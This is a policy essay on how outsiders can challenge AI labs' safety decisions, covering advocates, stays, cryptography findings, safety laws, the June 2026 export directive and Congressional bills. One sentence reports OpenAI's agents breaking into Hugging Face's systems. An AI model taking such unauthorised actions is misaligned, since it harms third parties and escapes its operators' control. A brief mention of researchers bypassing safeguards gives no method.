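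These advisers argue for privacy and civil liberties in general, or explain a technology to the judge, rather than represent a client. They can still change the result. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate. The judge largely agreed, an appeal court upheld the ruling on record-keeping in 2019, and the FBI had to change its rules.

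Court-appointed advisers are less help when a dispute is about facts, as most disputes about AI models are. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The applications relied on a familiar area of law, so the judges didn't have to appoint an adviser. Even if they had, an adviser who read only the applications would have missed what the FBI left out.

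### A cleared advocate inside a lab

A lab could have an advocate represent users it has cut off on secret evidence. Suppose its monitoring links a security tester's account to an attacker it has already banned, and the lab closes the account. It can't explain how it made the link without teaching attackers to avoid detection. An advocate who could read the logs might see that the only evidence is one shared internet address. The lab could then tell the tester only that the account seems to have shared a network with a banned user in late March. The tester might reply that they were at a security conference with 3,000 other people that week.

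Sometimes even the gist of the evidence would reveal too much. A British minister who won't disclose the gist may have to drop the allegation, but making a lab reopen an account that someone could use to attack power grids would be reckless. The lab could keep the account closed, provided a second reviewer had first heard the advocate's objections. Holding such a review for every refusal would be too expensive. It makes most sense when the lab withdraws access that somebody already depends on, or when it relies on evidence it won't describe.

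An advocate for the public would have a harder job, because the public wants both protection from attackers and access to useful tools. If the advocate always argued for caution, the lab would hear too little about the people who need the model. One solution is to have the advocate oppose whatever the lab proposes. The advocate would argue that a model is dangerous if the lab wants to release it, and speak for the defenders who would go without it if the lab wants to hold it back.

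For Heron 2, the advocate could read the annex the lab withheld, talk to the two committee members who wanted to test divided attacks first, and receive the hospitals' evidence. An embedded evaluator might see the same documents, but their job is to give a balanced opinion. The advocate would argue one side before the safety committee, which would have to answer.

British and American experience suggests that the lab shouldn't choose the advocate, and that the advocate needs technical staff and a way to ask outsiders questions without the lab's lawyers reading them first. The advocate should also be able to search the lab's internal records, because the file the lab prepares will omit anything the lab has overlooked or would rather not mention.

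### Stays, later review and expiry

A lab that can't wait for a full hearing has three options. It can accept a stay, which suspends the decision until a reviewer rules. It can act immediately and have someone review the decision soon afterwards. Or it can give the decision an expiry date, like the one in Heron 2's decision log.

Courts grant stays sparingly because they are powerful. Under the Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a judge asks whether the challenger is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, then considers the harm to others and the public interest. A lab could use much the same test. It would stop a competitor from delaying a release with a weak complaint, especially if each release could be stayed only once and for a few weeks at most.

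Decisions that have to take effect immediately are better suited to review afterward. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let regulators suspend a bank official facing criminal charges without a prior hearing. The official could get a hearing within 30 days and a decision within another 60. But a grand jury had already found enough evidence to charge him, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension wasn't baseless. A lab that closes an account because of an automated alert has no such assurance, so it should review the closure within days.

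Federal judges combine the options in temporary restraining orders. If damage is about to happen, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side. The order lasts 14 days at most unless the judge extends it, and the other side can ask to have it lifted on two days' notice.

A decision with an expiry date can easily last indefinitely if people renew it out of habit. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. A lab could guard against this by requiring each renewal to have new evidence and the agreement of someone who didn't make the original decision.

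### Which mistake can be undone

The right option depends mostly on how much a later reversal could fix. Suppose a flaw in a new model would let criminals do $50 million of damage a week, and a three-week review is certain to find it. If the model runs only on the lab's computers, the lab can release it, wait for the review and switch it off after $150 million of damage. If the lab has published the weights, the numbers needed to run the model, it can't switch off other people's copies. The damage might continue for a year, until defenders adapt, and total $2.6 billion.

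If one disputed release in 20 has such a flaw, a three-week stay prevents an average of $7.5 million of damage for the hosted model and $130 million for the published weights. If each week of delay costs a total of $10 million in lost benefits, the stay costs $30 million. It is well worth it for the weights but not for the hosted model, which the lab should release and review quickly.

| Decision | What a reversal can't repair | Default during a challenge |
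|---|---|---|
| Refuse or withdraw access | Work and security fixes missed meanwhile | Keep the restriction, but review it within days |
| Release a hosted model | Attacks that have already happened | Leave it online, unless the challenger meets the test for a stay |
| Publish weights or an attack method | Nearly everything | Wait, with a deadline for the review |
| Withhold a known weakness | Losses of people who weren't warned | Keep the method secret, but renew the decision regularly |

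A wrong restriction can usually be lifted, but it still does harm. The case in the last row is the most difficult because secrecy can also do permanent damage. Someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them after learning of a weakness in the encryption, and the sender can't take those messages back.

### The lattice findings of November 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Many newer systems, designed to resist future quantum computers, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 16, Anthropic privately gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices that its AI had found. It published the results on November 30.

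The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. This means that its running time grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets bigger. If *n* measures the size of each structured component, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises an exponential cost of 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². A quasi-polynomial cost of *n* to the power log₂*n* rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. (These figures illustrate growth. The real algorithm is vastly more expensive.)

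The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, found that the new attack did not break anything. The group's members include some of the cryptographers who had received the results early. Against the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible. Even against the smallest versions, it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the faster growth in *n* doesn't directly help an attacker.

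The group expected the attack to improve but couldn't say whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems, at the highest security level they can support. It also asked AI labs to share which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Outsiders need those negative results to judge how much a lab's silence about a system should reassure them.

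Anthropic handled publication fairly well. Independent experts had two weeks to review the results, and the public got their assessment along with the news. But Anthropic chose who saw the results, and nothing published suggests that the experts could have delayed publication.

The careful preparation did not prevent alarm either. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough on November 26, and that the group's new website, which promised a statement, added to the rumours. Knodel concludes that it is sometimes more responsible to wait before communicating.

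### The findings that stayed secret

The labs had also found weaknesses that they did not publish. On December 2, the NSA (the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency) and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but didn't name the systems affected. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and pointed to an order President Trump had signed in June to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

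Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders can't judge whether the companies and the government took too long to warn them.

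The government reportedly wanted AI labs to pause some research as well as be discreet. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) agrees that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

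Reuters's sources said the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei says the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

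### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that labs should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived years of attempts to break it. If American labs stop trying, they learn less about which systems are weak, while nobody can assume that researchers elsewhere will stop too. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

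The argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

A pause may be justified because a discovery can leak before anyone publishes it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work. Whoever steals a model's weights may also be able to use the model to find an attack it has found before, so discovery and disclosure are harder to separate for an AI lab than they were for a mathematician with a notebook. This risk supports a short pause while a lab secures its results and models, but it is a poor reason for an open-ended one, which would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that others may find. If the pause expired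 every few weeks, the government would have to explain what the lab still had to secure before extending it.

### Who could contest the secrecy

The labs are best placed to object, but they may not want to. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The experts who know the details also have reason to stay quiet. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, they have promised secrecy and could lose access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke out.

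If the findings are classified, a 2009 executive order lets people with authorised access challenge the classification inside the agency and then before an interagency panel. A bank that wants to know whether its encryption is safe can't use this process, because it doesn't have the classified information. The government also has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it knows about, but Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind encryption.

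Cryptographers have challenged secrecy in court. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because the licensing rules set no firm time limits and offered no prompt review by a court. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein had a written demand to challenge, whereas an outside researcher has no order to take to court if the NSA asks a lab to pause and the lab agrees.

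Clearances could also shut out the best reviewers. CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and at least five work at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work.

A workable challenge could start with a narrow question, such as whether to name the affected systems while keeping the attack secret. An advocate for the organisations that use them would argue that a hospital can't decide what to replace first without knowing which systems are weak. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. The NSA might answer that naming the systems would show foreign code-breakers where to look. But experts were already guessing in public, and several pointed to elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic. Keeping the name secret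 may therefore protect less than it did in October.

A small panel of cryptographers and government officials could hear both sides in private within two weeks. If it agreed to keep the name secret, its decision could lapse after 30 days unless the labs and the NSA made their case again. Automatic publication after a fixed deadline, which software researchers often use, would be too dangerous here because replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Google's Project Zero usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027. The panel could publish the date of each renewal and how many members disagreed without revealing anything about the mathematics.

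## What the law can compel

A panel on the secret encryption findings could meet only if the labs and the NSA agreed. Most other ways of challenging a lab also depend on the lab's consent, because it can refuse to set them up or can stop taking part. A legal duty binds the lab whether it agrees or not, but someone has to enforce it. Under the AI safety laws of California, New York and the European Union, the enforcer is usually a public official, who can decide not to act.

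### Three safety laws

| Law | What a large lab must do | Who can act on a breach | Can a private person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation | Not for the penalties, though some employees can sue over retaliation |
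| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No |
| The EU's AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not under the Act itself |

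*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that SB 53 makes a large lab's own framework legally binding, which is why The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. But the lab can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

If the hospitals from the earlier example thought a lab had broken its promise of sufficient safeguards, they could send their evidence to California's attorney general, who wouldn't have to investigate or even reply. A large lab must, however, let its own staff who work on risk report concerns anonymously, and must tell them every month what it is doing about those concerns.

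The law also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Most attacks on hospitals wouldn't qualify, because the law is mainly about catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack 40 hospitals and cost each $30 million, the damage would total $1.2 billion, but the lab could argue that these were 40 incidents. It could also point out that the law covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and that criminals directed these attacks.

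Customers might be able to enforce SB 53 without the attorney general. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money through an unlawful business practice sue for an injunction or their money back, sometimes even when the law the business broke gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's supreme court let bank customers sue this way over alleged violations of a federal law on savings accounts, although Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law directly. Someone who paid for a model because of a false safety statement could try the same with SB 53. The lab would argue that legislators left enforcement to the attorney general, and it might win. People who never bought anything from the lab would have an even weaker case.

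New York nearly went further than California. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The attorney general will therefore be able to ask whether a lab followed its framework and reported incidents on time, but not whether a release was reasonable. California's own proposals moved toward stricter rules in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that they included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for labs.

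### The European code of practice

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the EU has a code of practice that explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release, twice as long as METR had for its early assessment of Mythos 5.1. Evaluators may also need a version of the model without most of its safeguards. This commitment is the nearest thing to a legal duty of external review, but the lab picks the evaluator, and the full report goes to the Commission's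 AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary.

Kodama and Chen report that the Commission was due to start enforcing these rules in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

Outsiders have less power, because the Act gives a formal right to complain about these models only to "downstream providers", companies that build a lab's model into their own AI systems. A firm that sells hospital software based on the model could file a complaint, but the hospitals using that software could only send the Commission an ordinary letter. If the Commission did nothing, the hospitals would struggle to take it to court. EU judges generally require challengers to show that a decision concerns them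 individually, which most people can't do when everyone shares the risk.

An injured patient will soon have a better claim under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who makes a plausible case that a defective product hurt them can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This could reveal internal warnings about a release even if no regulator had asked for them, though only after the harm. The hospital couldn't bring such a claim because the rules compensate only individuals.

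### OpenAI and the attorneys general

Some of OpenAI's safety promises bind it more tightly than its framework does. OpenAI started as a charity, and attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to oppose its 2025 restructuring in return for commitments that included these promises.

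On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only its mission, not its stockholders' financial interests. The non-profit foundation can appoint and remove those directors. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

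The rule for directors is unusually strict. If minutes showed that they had overridden a safety objection because a competitor was about to release a better model, an attorney general could argue that OpenAI had broken its commitment, even if its Preparedness Framework allowed the decision. But outsiders have no right to see the minutes. California's attorney general can let a private person sue over the misuse of charitable assets, and a watchdog could apply for that permission. The attorney general could refuse, so a watchdog would probably do better to give the state's lawyers evidence and hope they use it.

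Anthropic was never a charity, but its stock market listing gave outsiders another way to challenge it, as stockholders. Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. A few foundations could afford that, and they would not need an official's permission to sue. They would probably lose unless the directors had been careless or had a conflict of interest, because the law protects informed, disinterested decisions that a person of sound judgment could approve. Stockholders can also sue if a company misleads investors about something important, which could include its safety record.

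### The right to fair procedure

California's courts require some private organisations to treat people fairly before shutting them out of a livelihood. The principle goes back at least to a 1944 case about a union that controlled jobs at a shipyard and refused Black workers full membership. The best-known modern case, *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2000), might help someone a lab has refused.

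Metropolitan Life kept lists of doctors its policyholders could see on favourable terms. In 1992 it removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, under a contract that let either side end it without cause. When Potvin asked why, the company eventually cited a history of malpractice claims. Potvin said other insurers then dropped him too.

California's supreme court ruled for Potvin, four to three. It held that an insurer must use a fair procedure to remove a doctor if the insurer is so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. The insurer couldn't avoid this duty with a contract clause allowing removal without cause. Potvin still had to prove that Metropolitan Life had that much power.

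The procedure can be simple. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the same court held that a private university disciplining a student must give notice of the accusations and a meaningful chance to respond, but need not hold a live hearing with cross-examination. A lab could meet a similar standard by emailing notice to the person affected and having a reviewer read the emailed reply.

The courts have not clearly extended this right to online platforms. People banned from platforms have usually sued on other grounds, and often lost. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court rejected a banned writer's claims, including breach of contract, because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms' decisions about what users post. A lab would find Section 230 harder to rely on in a dispute over access, because the applicant is asking to use the lab's own model, not asking the lab to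 publish anything.

A security tester who sued a lab for refusing access to its restricted model would probably lose today. The tester would have to show that an ordinary, competent professional can't do the job without that model. The lab could answer that its rivals run similar programmes and that many testers work without any of them. This could change if clients started to require testers to use the strongest models, or if the leading labs shared lists of people they had refused. The tester's position would then be close to Potvin's, and the clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic withdraw access in their "sole discretion" might not protect the two labs.

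Even a tester who won would get only the reasons for the refusal and a chance to answer them. That is still much more than OpenAI's Support staff can now offer. People who object to a model's release couldn't use the doctrine, because nobody has excluded them from anything.

### The June 2026 directive

Governments can also override a lab's decisions. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

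The government cited national security as the reason for the order. Anthropic said the government "did not provide specific details", according to The Peak Buzz's *Anthropic cuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access following government order*. By Anthropic's account, the order came after officials learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards.

Two days later, 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, already had equivalent abilities, and that it was dangerous to take good tools from defenders without a good reason (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). They wanted the government to lift the ban and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent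 process" for future risk assessments. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later reported nearly 150 signatories.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It tested several weaker models and found that they could do what the Amazon report described. It also built a new safeguard, which it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

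Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which hardly explains the decision. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complains that the administration never gave its reasons or said what had changed to make the model safe.

A German hospital that had been using Fable to check its software got no hearing or explanation and had nobody to appeal to. An American court might not have helped. The Commerce Department's export controls normally rest on a 2018 law that exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge couldn't have applied the usual test of whether the decision was arbitrary. Nobody could have made the government explain, for example, why it hadn't ordered Anthropic to fix the safeguard while keeping the model running. Constitutional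 claims would still have been possible, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

The government may have had good reasons for acting fast, and it reversed the order within 18 days. But it did so after private talks with the company, and it isn't clear whether the open letter made any difference. In the same month, ordinary complaints had got Anthropic to change its policy on weakened answers in two days. Moving the decision from the lab to the government brought in an official with a public mandate, but it left outsiders even less able to challenge the result.

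The limits on OpenAI's next release were even harder to contest, because the government issued no order. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, sees this as formalising a practice of government approval for frontier models. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal, and its customers may never learn what the government was worried about.

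### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would replace such improvised decisions with a statutory process. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They mention no special right of appeal for third parties in any of the proposals, so outsiders might have to rely mostly on general administrative law.

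The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest labs. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a firm would judge whether a lab's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. According to Sexton, a firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The revised version that Representative Lori Trahan released in November still sets no binding federal safety standards.

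No official would have to approve a release under this system, so outsiders would have no approval to challenge. If the Secretary saw a worrying report and did nothing, courts would presume they couldn't review that choice. But the July text requires the regulator to make its rules through the ordinary public process, so the hospitals could comment on a draft rule about divided attacks, or petition for one later. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive some of the assessment reports, so the hospitals could turn to a state official who might have seen the evidence.

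Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give challengers a specific, dated decision to contest. Courts can normally review a federal agency's final decision unless Congress has ruled that out, and a lab that was refused approval could sue.

Opponents of an approval would have more trouble. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a case by doctors who objected to the FDA's relaxed rules on an abortion drug, because the doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug and couldn't show that the rules had injured them. Someone who merely thought a new model was too dangerous would probably fail for the same reason. A hospital might succeed if criminals had already used an earlier version to attack it. People who wanted a model that the government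 had refused to approve might find it easier to sue, since courts have sometimes accepted that losing the chance to buy a product is an injury. Court challenges could therefore become biased towards loosening restrictions, as the labs' own appeals are.

Congress could fix this by adding a short clause to an AI law. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers a reactor licence, the Atomic Energy Act lets anyone whose interest may be affected ask for a hearing. The Clean Air Act goes further and lets private citizens sue polluters who break emission limits, after giving 60 days' notice so that the government can act first. A clause like the Clean Air Act's would let the hospitals enforce a lab's safety duties themselves if the regulator didn't.

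The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, was still a discussion draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow.

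*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" but doesn't specify whether the due process would extend to anyone besides the labs. Outsiders would gain most from another part of the bill, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a rule after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The hospitals might not benefit, because criminals who direct a model to attack them intend the attack.

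### Delay, capture and politics

The usual objection to government approval is that it would be too slow. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that labs release models every few months while agencies such as the FDA can take years. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. An agency that took a year to review each model would have several newer ones waiting before it finished, and it could block a model by never reaching a decision.

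A deadline would help, though Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. If the release goes ahead automatically, an overworked agency approves dangerous models by default. If the lab has to wait, defenders may go without a useful tool because the agency is short of staff. Sexton wants decisions to expire and to be reversible where possible, which would limit how long either mistake lasts. Even after the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

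A deadline is less useful for keeping auditors independent of the labs they audit. Sexton warns that verification firms could become rubber stamps because the labs would pay them, much as factories in Gujarat paid the auditors who reported false readings. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act's July text would require a firm to prove its independence from the AI industry, and the firm could lose its licence if it verified models that turned out to be inadequately protected. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which again leaves the hiring to the labs.

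In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen sent the Senate a letter asking it to make independent audits mandatory and to have the government, not the companies, set the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which signed the letter, shares the view that labs can't be trusted to write the rules. Labs do try to influence the rules, and a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop.

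Government evaluators can also come to depend on the labs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million. After the June directive, Anthropic offered to provide technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and computing power for their tests. This help is useful, but a regulator that borrows staff and computing power from a company may find it awkward to rule against that company. A larger budget would do more for the center's independence than another conflict-of-interest rule.

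The June directive also raised suspicions of political favouritism. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but was treated very differently, and asks whether the administration wanted to punish Anthropic after its relationship with the Department of War broke down. Anthropic had brought in a security researcher to assess Amazon's findings, and Axios reported that officials were calling the researcher a "radical Democrat". None of this proves that politics caused the order, but nobody could rule it out without published reasons.

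Private verification firms might keep some of the politics out, though under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would still make the final decision. Courts could do more if the law required written reasons and allowed judicial review, because a judge could then ask why the government had treated two similar models differently. The lab might not sue, since it will need the same officials' approval for its next model. Its customers and the people its models put at risk have less to lose by suing.
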